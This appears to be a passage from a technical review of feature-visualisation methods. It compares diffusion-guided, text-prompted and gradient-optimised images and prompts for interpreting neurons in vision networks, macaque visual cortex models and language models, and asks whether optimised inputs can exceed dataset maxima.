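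Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, then looked at four images per method for each of 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. Without knowing which method had made the images, they described what the images had in common and rated, from 1 to 4, how clear that shared content was. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
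|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Variation in descriptions | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

EnergyDPS's images were clearly easier to interpret at a similar activation, and all the raters agreed. The descriptions were only slightly more consistent than those for DiffExplainer. None of these measures tests whether a description is correct. Four sharp photographs of birds would score well for clarity even if the feature responded to a curved edge that birds have. The quality measures similarly favour diffusion models because these models produce photograph-like images whatever the feature is.

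EnergyDPS is slower than the optimisation methods in this comparison and uses more memory. EGG was faster than a competitor that needed 1,000 steps, which doesn't show that guidance is always faster. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural-looking evidence that the network relies on. For example, a feature that responds most to an isolated pattern of stripes might appear as a zebra or a striped shirt.

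### Choosing the guidance strength

Guidance that is too weak produces ordinary photographs, while guidance that is too strong brings back the problems of optimising pixels. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested four strengths (λ = 1, 2, 5 and 10) on 150 V4 neurons. Stronger guidance increased the predicted response but gave less weight to making the image look natural. At suitable settings, the natural-looking images were about as effective as a selection of strongly activating photographs. To get the highest activations in their comparison with gradient ascent, they used λ = 10 for the Gaussian model and λ = 5 for the Attention model, so a good setting for one network may not suit another.

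Strong guidance also reduces variety, as the three-type example shows. If a neuron responds strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another, increasing β first makes both kinds more common, then makes the second disappear. Varied samples at a high β are therefore good evidence that several kinds of image activate the neuron strongly, but similar samples don't rule out weaker responses to other kinds.

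There may also be no natural place to stop increasing β. If activations have an exponential tail of scale s, the frequency of images with a high activation a falls as e^(−a/s), and tilting multiplies it by e^(βa). Once β reaches 1/s, the tilt cancels this decline, and only the highest activation an image can produce limits the result. A small increase in β near that point could turn a varied set of photographs into a set of extreme images.

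Many unrelated images can apparently activate a feature to a similar degree. Zhou and colleagues guided image generation with two signals at once, the same feature's activation and a CLIP score for how well the image matched a fixed piece of text. In four examples, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the images came to show very different things. The image that appears therefore also depends on whatever else influences the generator, including DiG-IN's starting prompt and the biases a diffusion model learned from its training images.

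### Moving to a learned region instead of following a gradient

*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Vis-Lens, a method that needs no gradient from the neuron and no optimisation for each image. Vis-Lens first learns where strongly activating images lie. It trains a small network to compress each image's CLIP embedding, the vector CLIP uses to represent the image, into a code and rebuild the embedding from that code. Training also pulls the codes of images with above-average activations towards one centre and the codes of images with below-average activations towards another. The further an image's activation is from average, the more tightly training holds its code to the centre.

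To make a new image, Vis-Lens takes the code z of an ordinary photograph and moves it towards the centre μ for high activation:

z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z

With α = 0.5, the new code lies halfway between the photograph and the centre. The network turns it back into a CLIP embedding, from which Stable Diffusion generates an image. A higher α brings the code closer to the centre and keeps less of the original photograph, so α works much like guidance strength.

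Zhao and colleagues tested Vis-Lens on seven regions of the human brain, using a separate network to predict the responses. They compared it with BrainACTIV, which fits a single direction in CLIP's space and moves along it to raise activation or against it to lower activation. Vis-Lens raised the predicted activation more than BrainACTIV in three regions, less in another three, and by the same amount in one. Vis-Lens was much better at lowering activation, succeeding in all seven regions, while BrainACTIV raised it in four of them. This supports using separate centres, since the images that suppress a region need not be the opposite of those that excite it. The images from Vis-Lens were also closer to natural photographs on a standard measure.

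The evidence for artificial neurons consists of two examples. The first was a unit in the middle of a SimCLR network that responded most strongly to photographs of insects on green plants. Vis-Lens's images matched this theme better than BrainACTIV's and activated the unit more. The second was a unit in the middle layers of a vision transformer. Vis-Lens again produced stronger activations, but Zhao and colleagues found the concept behind the images more ambiguous. One possible reason is that Vis-Lens draws all strongly activating images towards a single centre. If a unit responds to two unrelated things, that centre may lie between them, and an image from there could activate the unit without clearly showing either.

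## Generating images from a text description alone

The methods so far all use a neuron's responses to steer the image, but text-only prompting does not measure those responses until the images are complete. A researcher or a language model describes what the neuron seems to detect, a text-to-image model generates images from the description, and the network under study processes them. If the description is correct and the images match it, the neuron should respond strongly.

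### From a description to an activation

The description usually states what the dataset images that most activate the neuron have in common, such as "a thin curved metal edge on a pale background". The text-to-image model then makes several images from different starting noise, because any single image also contains details that aren't in the description. The researcher compares the neuron's activations on these images with its activations on ordinary photographs.

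CoSy, published in 2024, turned this procedure into a test of neuron descriptions. One of its scores is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph. Suppose three generated images have activations of 6, 4 and 1, and three controls have 5, 2 and 0. The generated image has the higher activation in six of the nine pairs, so the score is 0.67. A description unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5. SAND, a 2025 method for describing neurons, also included a test with generated images.

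MAIA, also from 2024, runs such tests in a loop. A vision-language model proposes an explanation, generates or edits images to test it, and uses the measured activations to choose the next experiment. Only its initial prompts can strictly count as text-only, because earlier activations influence the later ones.

### Optimising the prompt against the neuron

Some methods also produce a prompt but don't start from a description. They search for the prompt with the neuron's gradient, much as other methods search for a latent code. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, did this with continuous vectors. DiffExplainer replaces the vectors for some of a prompt's tokens, which are words or parts of words, with free numbers and adjusts them by gradient ascent:

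t∗ = argmax E[a(G(t, z))]

Here t is the sequence of token vectors, z is the starting noise, and E is the average over different values of z. If z stayed the same, the search would find a prompt that works only with that noise, so DiffExplainer draws new noise at every step of the search. It also uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, so computing the gradient takes less work.

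The prompt can include ordinary words alongside the free vectors. If it begins with "A texture of" or "A shape of", the search is for the texture or shape that most activates the neuron. But the optimised vectors don't usually correspond to words, so a researcher still has to interpret the images.

For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, DiffExplainer produced flowers without a bee, while the fc6 generator produced bees. DiffExplainer also produced the US flag for "flagpole", and dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled". Pennisi and colleagues interpret these images as evidence of biases that don't show in the older generator's images. If flowers alone give a high score for "bee", the network relies on flowers to some extent, but not necessarily more than on bees. The search sometimes gets stuck in a local optimum, depending on the random seed, so the bees may be missing only because of where the search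 began.

DiffExplainer's images did moderately well in a user study. One hundred computer science students rated from 1 to 5 how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, compared with 2.40 for an earlier method that optimises the pixels of a photograph.

Pennisi and colleagues also tried to detect spurious cues automatically. For each class, they took the five neurons that contribute most to the network's decision and generated ten images per neuron. They used a segmentation model to measure how much of each image the class object covered, and classified a neuron as spurious if the average was low. They then compared the results with Salient ImageNet, where people had labelled the same neurons. For animals and other living things, agreement exceeded 80% in classes where people had labelled either all or none of the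 neurons spurious. In mixed classes, it fell to about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve, since half of the neurons in those classes were labelled spurious. Pennisi and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong, because people assigned them by looking at heatmaps that often highlight several things.

#### Restricting the search to real words

*DEXTER* searches for prompts that people can read. It starts with a sentence with blanks, which BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills in. BERT's weights stay fixed. The search adjusts a set of vectors placed in front of the sentence, which changes which words BERT fills in. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the gradient passes from the neuron back through the image and the words to the vectors.

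Choosing a word is a discrete step, which normally has no useful gradient. DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, which selects one word at random according to BERT's scores but computes the gradient as though the choice were continuous. DiffExplainer had already tried this with a single word. For "bee", one result was "a picture of flower cluster".

The gradient was often too weak by the time it reached the vectors, so DEXTER adds a second objective. It records the average activation for every word tried in each blank and trains the vectors to favour the word with the highest average so far. It uses an average because a poor word could, by chance, produce one image with a high activation.

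They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, half with spurious cues and half with core features of the object. Each method made 100 images per class. The table gives the average number that activated the target class:

| Source of the prompt | Classes with spurious cues | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer captions | 33.2 | 47.7 |
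| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

The class name and the ChatGPT description are text-only prompts, so this compares them directly with optimised ones. Where the network relied on the object itself, the class name worked almost as well as DEXTER, and ChatGPT's longer description did slightly worse. DEXTER did better where the network relied on something else, such as the snow around a dog sled, which makes sense because the class name doesn't mention it. But with only 15 classes in each group and standard deviations above 30 points, even a gap of 20 points could be due to chance. The DiffExplainer row tests captions instead of the optimised vectors, so it mainly shows how much can be lost by using a caption.

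A poor optimised prompt is weak evidence that no good prompt exists, because the search may have missed one. Without the second objective, optimised multi-word prompts activated the target class in an average of 11.8 images out of 100, compared with 64.7 when the prompt was just the class name.

In another study, 100 people compared the images from both methods with the image regions that activated the same neurons. They chose DEXTER more often for concepts and context, and DiffExplainer more often for shape, texture and colour. This fits the difference between the methods, because DiffExplainer's continuous vectors can specify a texture that no word describes exactly.

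But readable words have practical uses. In one test, DEXTER found words associated with a classifier's "blonde" class. The developers used the words to pick out groups of photographs on which the classifier might do badly, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. The new classifier was 91.3% accurate on the worst group, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training.

### Three ways a description can fail

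If images made from text don't activate a neuron, the description may be wrong. For example, it may name the branch when the neuron detects the bird. Lad and colleagues point out that vision-language models tend to focus on what an object is, while neurons in early and middle visual areas often respond to geometry. The models are also poor at comparing many images at once, particularly when the images share only an orientation or a contour shape.

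A correct description can also produce an inaccurate image. Text-to-image models often put things in the wrong place or draw them at the wrong size or angle. They may also leave out a small detail that is essential for activating the neuron, because the image still matches the prompt reasonably well without it.

Sometimes no ordinary phrase describes what most activates the neuron. It might respond to a texture between fur and dry grass, a curve near the upper left corner, or green only where it meets a dark edge. A person could describe some of these with measurements, but that helps only if the text-to-image model can produce images that match them.

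A low activation doesn't show which of these went wrong. A useful control would be to caption each of the neuron's strongest photographs separately, generate new images from those captions, and measure the neuron again. If these images activate the neuron but images from the general description don't, the description has probably missed something. If these images also fail, the problem is more likely to lie in the captions or the image generation. Lad and colleagues generated images from detailed captions of photographs, but checked them by comparing their features in the vision encoder DINOv3, not by measuring each neuron's response.

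### The information bottleneck argument

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that prompts can't express many of the features inside a network, and backs this up with a theorem. It uses the same setting as exponential tilting. Let p be the distribution of images that a diffusion model produces without guidance, which stands in for natural images. Let q∗ be the tilted distribution with an average activation of m, and let q be the distribution of images from some prompt whose average is at least m. The theorem states that:

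KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q∗‖p) + KL(q‖q∗)

The prompt's images are further from natural images than they need to be, by at least the divergence between q and q∗.

The proof is short. Since q∗(x) = p(x)·e^(βa(x))/Z, the logarithm of q∗(x)/p(x) is βa(x) − log Z for every image. Averaging this over the prompt's images gives:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q∗) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z

Applying the same step to q∗ gives KL(q∗‖p) = βm − log Z. The average activation under q is at least m and β is not negative, so subtracting one equation from the other gives the theorem.

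The earlier example had three types of image, with activations of 0, 1 and 4. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gave them probabilities of 0.53, 0.14 and 0.32, with an average activation of 1.44 and a KL divergence of 0.91 from natural images. Suppose the only prompt that reaches this average never produces the middle type and produces the other two with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. The KL divergence from natural images rises to 1.07, so the penalty for using the prompt is 0.16. A researcher would also never learn from its images that the middle type activates the neuron.

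#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the tilted distribution exists and that at least one prompt reaches the target activation. Its criterion is preserving closeness to natural images, which does not directly measure whether people can understand the images.

More importantly, the proof doesn't depend on any property of language. The inequality holds for every restricted set of distributions, including those produced by a generator such as BigGAN. The penalty would be zero if a prompt produced exactly the tilted distribution, so the theorem doesn't establish how restrictive prompts are. That depends on how far the distributions produced by real prompts are from the tilted distribution, which nobody has measured for real neurons.

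In the comparison with EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer's images activated the feature about as strongly but were much less clear. This indirect evidence suggests that, with continuous vectors, the bottleneck may affect what the images show more than how strongly they activate the feature.

In the one case reported, DEXTER's prompts, which use real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature for which the other methods reached about 15. *A Distributional View* attributes this to a tighter bottleneck. But it also describes the other methods' images of that feature as wing-like and reports that DEXTER's optimisation was unstable, so the search may have missed an ordinary word, such as "wing", that would have worked. Trying the prompt "a wing" would help settle the question.

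#### Counting the bits

Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much of an image a prompt leaves undetermined. Stable Diffusion 1.5 accepts prompts of up to 75 tokens, excluding the start and end markers, from a vocabulary of 49,408. Each token can carry at most log₂(49,408) ≈ 15.6 bits, so a full prompt can carry at most about 1,170. The latent image that the model denoises has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 continuous values. Recording one bit about each value would take 14 times as many bits as the prompt can hold. The prompt limits which images are likely, but the random seed determines most of the details.

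This is only an illustration, which the theorem doesn't depend on, and it is easy to read too much into it. About 20 bits are enough to pick out one photograph from the 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set, so 1,170 bits could distinguish far more images than anyone will ever make. For a preference such as the exact angle of an edge, the lack of control over the image matters more than the capacity of the prompt. An angle to the nearest degree takes fewer than eight bits, and anyone can type "an edge tilted by 37 degrees", but the model may not draw it at that angle.

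Researchers can recover some control by generating many images and keeping the one that activates the neuron most. This selects for details that the prompt left to chance, so the final image no longer reflects the text alone.

### Describing neurons in the monkey visual system

The study by Lad and colleagues is probably the largest test of text descriptions on visual neurons, covering 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. Its main V4 result, given in the opening discussion of percentiles, came partly from the words and partly from a search afterwards.

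#### From photographs to prompts

The researchers adjusted the ImageNet photographs so that differences in contrast couldn't determine which 15 activated a neuron most. Many neurons fire at a steady baseline rate, which an image can reduce. For these neurons, 343 in V1 and 166 in V4, the researchers also used the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses.

The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph separately, then summarised what the 15 captions had in common. Such models are poor at comparing images but much better at comparing texts. Its instructions were to describe visible properties instead of naming objects, for example "a thin curved metallic edge" instead of "a tool". The summary also had to state which properties could vary, where the feature appeared, and roughly how much of the image it filled.

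From each summary, Gemini wrote 15 prompts for different scenes that contained the feature. Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model, generated one image from each prompt. The researchers didn't revise the summary after this point, even if the images failed to activate the neuron.

The summaries for V1 described edges, spacing and contrast, and those for V4 described combinations of shape, colour and texture. Both match what neuroscientists already knew, although the procedure had no special information about either area. One V4 neuron responded to round, glossy, eye-like forms. The generated images showed these forms clearly, but didn't fully reflect that the background colour could vary.

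#### Why the images had to be rotated

The descriptions were more accurate about what activated a neuron than about its position, size or angle in the image. The prompts also described these properties in words, not numbers or coordinates. This matters most in V1, where neurons are sharply tuned to orientation. If a neuron responded only to edges within 15 degrees of its preferred angle, an edge drawn at a random angle would have a one in six chance of activating it, even if the rest of the description were accurate.

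Lad and colleagues therefore tested many versions of each image on the digital twin and kept the one with the strongest predicted response, or the weakest if the aim was to suppress the neuron. They allowed any rotation, shifts of up to 1.5% of the image size, and scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1. To keep the procedure uniform, they used the same ranges for V4 neurons, although these are generally less sensitive to orientation.

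The text may specify an edge of the right width and contrast, but the angle comes from the search over rotations, so the final activation depends on both the text and the search.

#### How far into the extremes the images reached

The table shows the percentage of neurons whose response to the best image was among the most extreme 5% or 1% of responses to natural photographs. "Random" refers to random photographs after the same search over rotations, shifts and scales.

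| Area and aim | Extreme 5%, described | Extreme 5%, random | Extreme 1%, described | Extreme 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppress | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, activate | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppress | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The descriptions clearly helped, but the comparison with random photographs probably exaggerates how much. The figures for described images use the best image made for each neuron. With 15 random photographs, the chance that at least one falls in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, even without rotation. The reported 8.8% is far lower, so the random figures can't be the best of 15. For the top 1%, the chance is about 14%. The described images in V4 and the activating images in V1 still exceed these chance levels by a wide margin. The result for suppression in V1 is much less impressive,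 since 56.6% is barely above 54%, though 47.8% at the 1% level is well above 14%.

Lad and colleagues suggest several reasons why suppression in V1 was harder to describe. An edge can have the wrong angle, position or width for a neuron, so the least activating photographs may have little in common. The problem could also lie in language itself, in the model that writes the descriptions, or in the model that generates images from them. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

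#### Do the images preserve differences between neurons?

An image can activate a neuron strongly without capturing how that neuron differs from others. Lad and colleagues therefore compared how the population responded to each neuron's strongest photographs and to the images made from that neuron's description. They calculated the similarity between every pair of neurons from each set of responses. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. The V1 images reached the top 5% as often as the V4 images, so the descriptions seem to have lost distinctions between V1 neurons that the top 5% measure doesn't detect.

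Generating images from the descriptions also recovered some structure that was hard to measure in the text. In V1, the similarities between neurons correlated at 0.23 with the similarities between their written descriptions and at 0.34 with those between the resulting images. In V4, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43. The images can't contain more information about a neuron than the text they came from, so the improvement probably reflects the text-to-image model's knowledge of what the words look like, although the two comparisons also used different encoders.

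#### Limits of the evidence

All the responses came from digital twins, not from monkeys looking at the new images. The study also included only neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The excluded V4 neurons could be harder to describe.

ImageNet influenced almost every stage. The photographs that most activated the neurons came from it, the V4 twin used a ResNet-50-type network, and the training data of the captioning and drawing models probably overlapped with it a lot. Features common in ImageNet are therefore likely to be easy for these models to caption, draw and recognise. The random photographs share some of these advantages, so the overlap can't explain the whole result, but the descriptions might work less well on medical scans or abstract patterns. The researchers also refined their instructions on a small, separate set of V4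 neurons and didn't test how much the exact wording matters.

### Why use text if optimisation can reach further?

A text prompt lets a researcher test a hypothesis stated in advance. An optimiser produces an image for every neuron, which someone then has to interpret. If the image shows a bee on a flower, they could name the bee, the flower or the yellow stripes as the feature that activates the neuron. If a researcher instead writes the prompt "yellow and black stripes" before measuring the activation, the result can show that their hypothesis was wrong.

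Text also makes it easy to change one part of a hypothesis at a time. For the "bee" neuron, a researcher could ask for a bee on a white background, a flower without insects, and a bee on a flower. Suppose the average activations were 2, 6 and 7. The flower would account for most of the response, and the bee would add only a little. The researcher still has to look at the images, because a text-to-image model may add a flower to a picture of a bee even if the prompt doesn't mention one. MAIA can help here because it can edit an image to remove the flower and leave most of the picture unchanged.

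Text prompts are useful for testing a description of what activates a neuron because they don't follow the neuron's gradient. A search that follows the gradient may exploit details the researcher never thought of, which prompting with text alone prevents. How strongly the images activate the neuron matters less in this test than whether they activate it more than images made from a competing description. How their activations compare with the dataset maximum is a separate question.

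A drawback is that someone has to think of the right hypothesis. Optimised images can help with that, and *DEXTER* gives an example of combining the two approaches. After the search had found images for a class, a language model wrote a report on what the classifier seemed to rely on. The developers then added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which suggests that the cues mattered to it and that the language model hadn't invented them.

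## Whether an optimised image can exceed the strongest training image

An optimiser can try images that nobody has photographed, so it might find one that activates a neuron more strongly than any image in the dataset. Whether it does depends on which images it can make and how well it searches among them.

### The argument from sets

The highest activation over all pixel arrays is at least as high as the highest in the dataset, because every photograph is a pixel array. The highest activation over a generator's images may be lower, because the generator may not be able to produce the photographs that activate the neuron most.

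An optimiser that can change each pixel independently can almost always exceed the strongest training image. If gradient ascent starts from that image, a small enough step will raise the activation, unless every pixel's gradient is zero or would push the pixel outside its allowed range. The new image may look identical to the original, so a ratio just above 1 between their activations is almost no evidence of what the neuron detects.

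The guarantee is weaker when the search uses a generator. Researchers can look for the code h₀ whose image comes closest to the strongest photograph. A search that starts from h₀ and keeps its best image can't end below a(G(h₀)), the activation of this reconstruction. If the photograph has an activation of 8.0 and its reconstruction 7.1, the search has to gain only 0.9 to equal the dataset maximum. But if the reconstruction loses the detail that activates the neuron and reaches only 1.5, the search has to gain 6.5.

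A latent search tries only a tiny fraction of the images the generator can make, so the activation of its best image is a lower bound on the highest activation the generator could reach. A ratio above 1 therefore proves that the generator can beat the dataset, but a ratio below 1 may only mean that the search missed a stronger image.

### Why a search can fall short

The search may stop at a local maximum. Augustin and colleagues show two DiG-IN images for a neuron whose best starting prompt named a hill. Their activations are 7.90 and 15.13, which are 1.04 and 2.00 times the strongest training photograph's 7.57. A researcher who made only one image could easily have concluded that generated images barely exceed the strongest photograph for this neuron.

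A strong preference for natural images can also limit the activation, because the strongest images may be far from ordinary ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* measured this for one feature using KID, a distance between two sets of images. Two sets that a diffusion model generated without guidance were 0.32 apart. Guided images with an average activation of 6.17 were 29.7 from the unguided ones, and those with an average of 16.17 were 64.7 away.

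Finally, the generator may be unable to draw what most activates the neuron. Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel into one of a Clumber spaniel. Stable Diffusion didn't associate "Clumber" with a dog and drew a person instead. DiG-IN's optimisation recovered the background but not the dog, and the classifier's probability for the breed rose only from 0.00 to 0.03. Stable Diffusion may well be able to draw a Clumber, but the search started too far from one to find it.

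Reconstructing the strongest photograph can help separate these causes. If the reconstruction activates the neuron strongly but the search ends at a lower activation, the problem is the search or its bias toward natural images. If no reconstruction activates the neuron, the generator probably can't produce the pattern.

### What the comparisons found

Several studies of latent codes and diffusion models compared generated images with strongly activating photographs, but the photographs they used for comparison differ greatly between studies. The text-only results come from the two example images that Augustin and colleagues show for each of three neurons.

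| Network and neurons | Method | Reference images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, goldfish class neuron | fc6 generator, genetic algorithm | Best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs | Ratio 2.36 |
| Six classifiers, several layers | fc6 generator, genetic algorithm | Best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs | Higher, except in early layers of two classifiers |
| Macaque IT cortex, 46 experiments | fc6 generator, genetic algorithm | Natural images shown to the monkey | Significantly higher in 24, lower in 1 |
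| SE-ResNet-D 152, 16 neurons | DiG-IN | ImageNet training-set maximum | Ratios 1.03 to 2.09, median 1.65 |
| SE-ResNet-D 152, 3 neurons | Stable Diffusion, text only | Strongest training photograph shown | Ratios 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Models of macaque V4 neurons | EGG, natural-looking images | A selection of strongly activating photographs | About equal |
| DINOv3, 100 transcoder features | EnergyDPS | Four strongest ImageNet photographs | Matched by design |

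Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish result looks the most impressive, but it compares the optimised image with a random sample of only 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample contains only about ten goldfish. If activations have an exponential tail, using the full training set would raise the expected maximum by about half, which would reduce the ratio of the optimised image's activation to that maximum from 2.36 to about 1.6.

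DiG-IN provides the best evidence that generated images can activate a neuron more strongly than any training image. The comparison is strict because it sets the average activation of several generated images against the highest activation from any training photograph. The evidence's main weakness is that the neurons were not a random sample.

The text-only ratios are much lower, but the prompts were simple phrases such as "a photograph of a hill", so these results don't establish how high a ratio a detailed description could produce.

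The EnergyDPS study doesn't test whether an optimised image can produce a higher activation than the strongest training image, because its developers deliberately matched the activations. They switched the guidance off whenever the activation rose above a preset cap.

### Searching for prompts in language models

The same question arises for language models, where a prompt takes the place of the image. A prompt consists of tokens, so a search can't change it slightly, only replace one token with another. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) for this purpose. It gives each prompt t a score:

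L(t) = a(t) − λ · H(t)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token on average. Ordinary text has a low H. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 8 and an H of 5, and another has 10 and 8. With λ = 0.5 their scores are 5.5 and 6, so the stranger prompt scores higher. With λ = 1 they are 3 and 2, so the more ordinary prompt does. The best λ differs between neurons, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each selected with a different λ.

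In each round, EPO uses the gradient to estimate how much every possible token replacement would improve each of its eight prompts. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by one of the 512 most promising candidates for that position. It then runs all 256 variants through the model and keeps the best for each λ. After every 30 rounds, it discards all but one of the eight prompts, which helps it escape local maxima. A full run has 300 rounds.

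Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". They compared EPO's prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. Passages of that length in the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7. EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 were not much stranger than ordinary text, yet their activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset's. The strongest prompt had an activation of 10.2, but its cross-entropy was 8.2, about four standard deviations above average.

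Sixty runs from different random prompts reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so a single run could have given a misleading answer.

The advantage also depended on how natural the prompts had to be. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched 100 million tokens of the Pile for the text that lay furthest along each one. EPO found prompts that lay further along than the dataset search did when cross-entropy was unlimited, but the dataset search did slightly better when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

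Other researchers applied EPO to SAE features in the small language model GPT-2 and found prompts that activated some features more than any of 24,576 dataset prompts did. At 128 tokens each, those dataset prompts total about 3.1 million tokens. The Pythia comparison used 500 million, about 160 times as many, so the highest dataset activation for GPT-2 was probably easier to beat.

#### Measuring the result against a dataset

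*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) used two measures, the activation ratio and the activation rank, both based on the strongest dataset examples. The activation rank is the place that the optimised prompt would take among the 15 strongest distinct examples, from 1 if it beats them all to 16 if it beats none.

A prompt can rank near the top despite having a low ratio. Suppose the strongest example has an activation of 12 and the next has 8. A prompt with an activation of 9 has a ratio of only 0.75 but a rank of 2, which shows that the ratio is low because of one exceptional example. It is worth reporting both measures, because a rank of 1 could mean a ratio of 1.01 or 3.

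The search method ADAPT first builds prompts one token at a time, keeping the most activating ones. It then replaces tokens much as EPO does, but divides the prompts into three separate groups so that variations of one early success can't replace all the others. On 486 SAE features from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO for 78.6% of features. When a method fails to exceed the strongest dataset example, the cause may therefore be how it searches.

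Even from a good prompt, results can vary between runs. Cardoso and colleagues repeatedly ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that EPO extends, from the same prompts on 50 features, most of them hard to activate. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same prompt was 0.20 times the dataset maximum, so two such runs could easily reach 0.9 and 1.1 times that maximum.

Cardoso and colleagues also asked whether high ratios came from meaningless prompts. Three people rated how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the expected pattern. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which doesn't favour readable text, activation correlated with ratings at 0.645, and most prompts with a ratio above 1 were easy to interpret. This suggests that most high ratios didn't come from meaningless prompts, but one rater was an author, and the raters saw each feature's explanation and strongest dataset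 examples. The result may also not apply to images, where an optimiser can spread tiny changes over thousands of pixels.

### What an excess can mean

#### A purer or exaggerated feature

A photograph usually contains things that don't activate the neuron. An optimiser can remove them, and enlarge or repeat the pattern that does. If the activation is averaged over the whole map and the pattern covers a quarter of the photograph, an image filled with the pattern has four times the photograph's activation, even though the neuron responds no more strongly at any one place.

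This could explain part of DiG-IN's advantage. The neurons it examines come from just before the final classification layer, where networks of this type usually average each map. An image filled with water or sand would then score higher than a photograph that also contains a boat or a crab. Measuring the peak of the map as well as its average would show how much of the advantage comes from covering more of the image.

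#### A combination absent from the data

The Pythia neuron responds to "i.e." and to "for example", but EPO produced "i.e. for example", which activates it even more. Few writers would put the two together, and the dataset search didn't find the combination. Thompson and colleagues suggest that such prompts work because the neuron responds to several phrases and their effects add up.

An image could do the same by putting fur, a pointed ear and a wet nose closer together than they occur on any animal. Such an image can help explain how the network computes the neuron's response, but it is a poor guide to what the neuron usually responds to in photographs.

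Removing one part at a time can test this explanation. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token in a prompt and recorded how far the activation fell. For an image, researchers could edit out the ear or the nose and measure the activation again. If removing either one lowers the activation, the excess depends on having both.

#### An adversarial maximum

The excess may also come from patterns that mean nothing to people. The pixel method that Augustin and colleagues compared with DiG-IN produced such patterns for a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to dry grass, as it had for the sand neuron. Starting from a photograph with an activation of 3.23, the pixel method reached 14.07, while DiG-IN reached 5.88 by adding more dry grass. Comparing only the activations would therefore favour the less informative image.

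The classifier's final decision does not reliably reveal such patterns. In another photograph, the pixel method raised the neuron's activation to 14.51 and DiG-IN raised it to 6.78, yet the classifier gave "prairie chicken" a probability of 0.80 both times. A natural-looking edit can also reduce the class probability. In one photograph, DiG-IN raised the activation of a bee-related neuron from 9.19 to 15.67, but the probability of "bee" fell from 0.55 to 0.22.

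More than one of these explanations can apply to the same image. It might enlarge a real pattern and also contain faint noise that adds to the activation, so researchers should measure how much of the excess disappears when they disturb the noise.

### How to make the comparison fair

Optimised and training images should be preprocessed in the same way. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used a diffusion model that produces colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, but their neuron models take greyscale images of 100 by 100. They included the conversion in the optimisation, so the search couldn't benefit from colours or fine details that the neuron models never receive. Researchers should also save the optimised image as an ordinary image file and reload it before measuring its activation, because saving rounds the pixel values and can remove faint noise. They must also calculate the activation in the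 same way for both images. EnergyDPS, for example, adds 30% of the activation map's peak to 70% of its average, so its activations aren't comparable with simple averages.

**Dataset.** Papers should state the name and size of the dataset, which should ideally be the network's own training set.

**Search budget.** It is hard to give a dataset search and an optimiser equal budgets. *A Distributional View* reports that searching ImageNet for one feature took 4,252 seconds on an H100 graphics card, while making one image took 48 seconds with MACO, 96 with EnergyDPS and 217 with DiffExplainer. The search therefore took as long as making 44 EnergyDPS images. But a single pass through the dataset can record every feature, which reduces the time to about 4 seconds per feature for 1,000 features. Papers should at least state how many images each method ran through the network and how many final images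 they chose from, because a latent search that tries 10,000 images has a large advantage over a method that makes ten from text.

An optimiser can also adjust the position and size of its pattern. A fair test would allow some of the same adjustments to the strongest photographs, for example by trying different crops of the top 100. Lad and colleagues did something similar when they rotated, scaled and shifted their random photographs.

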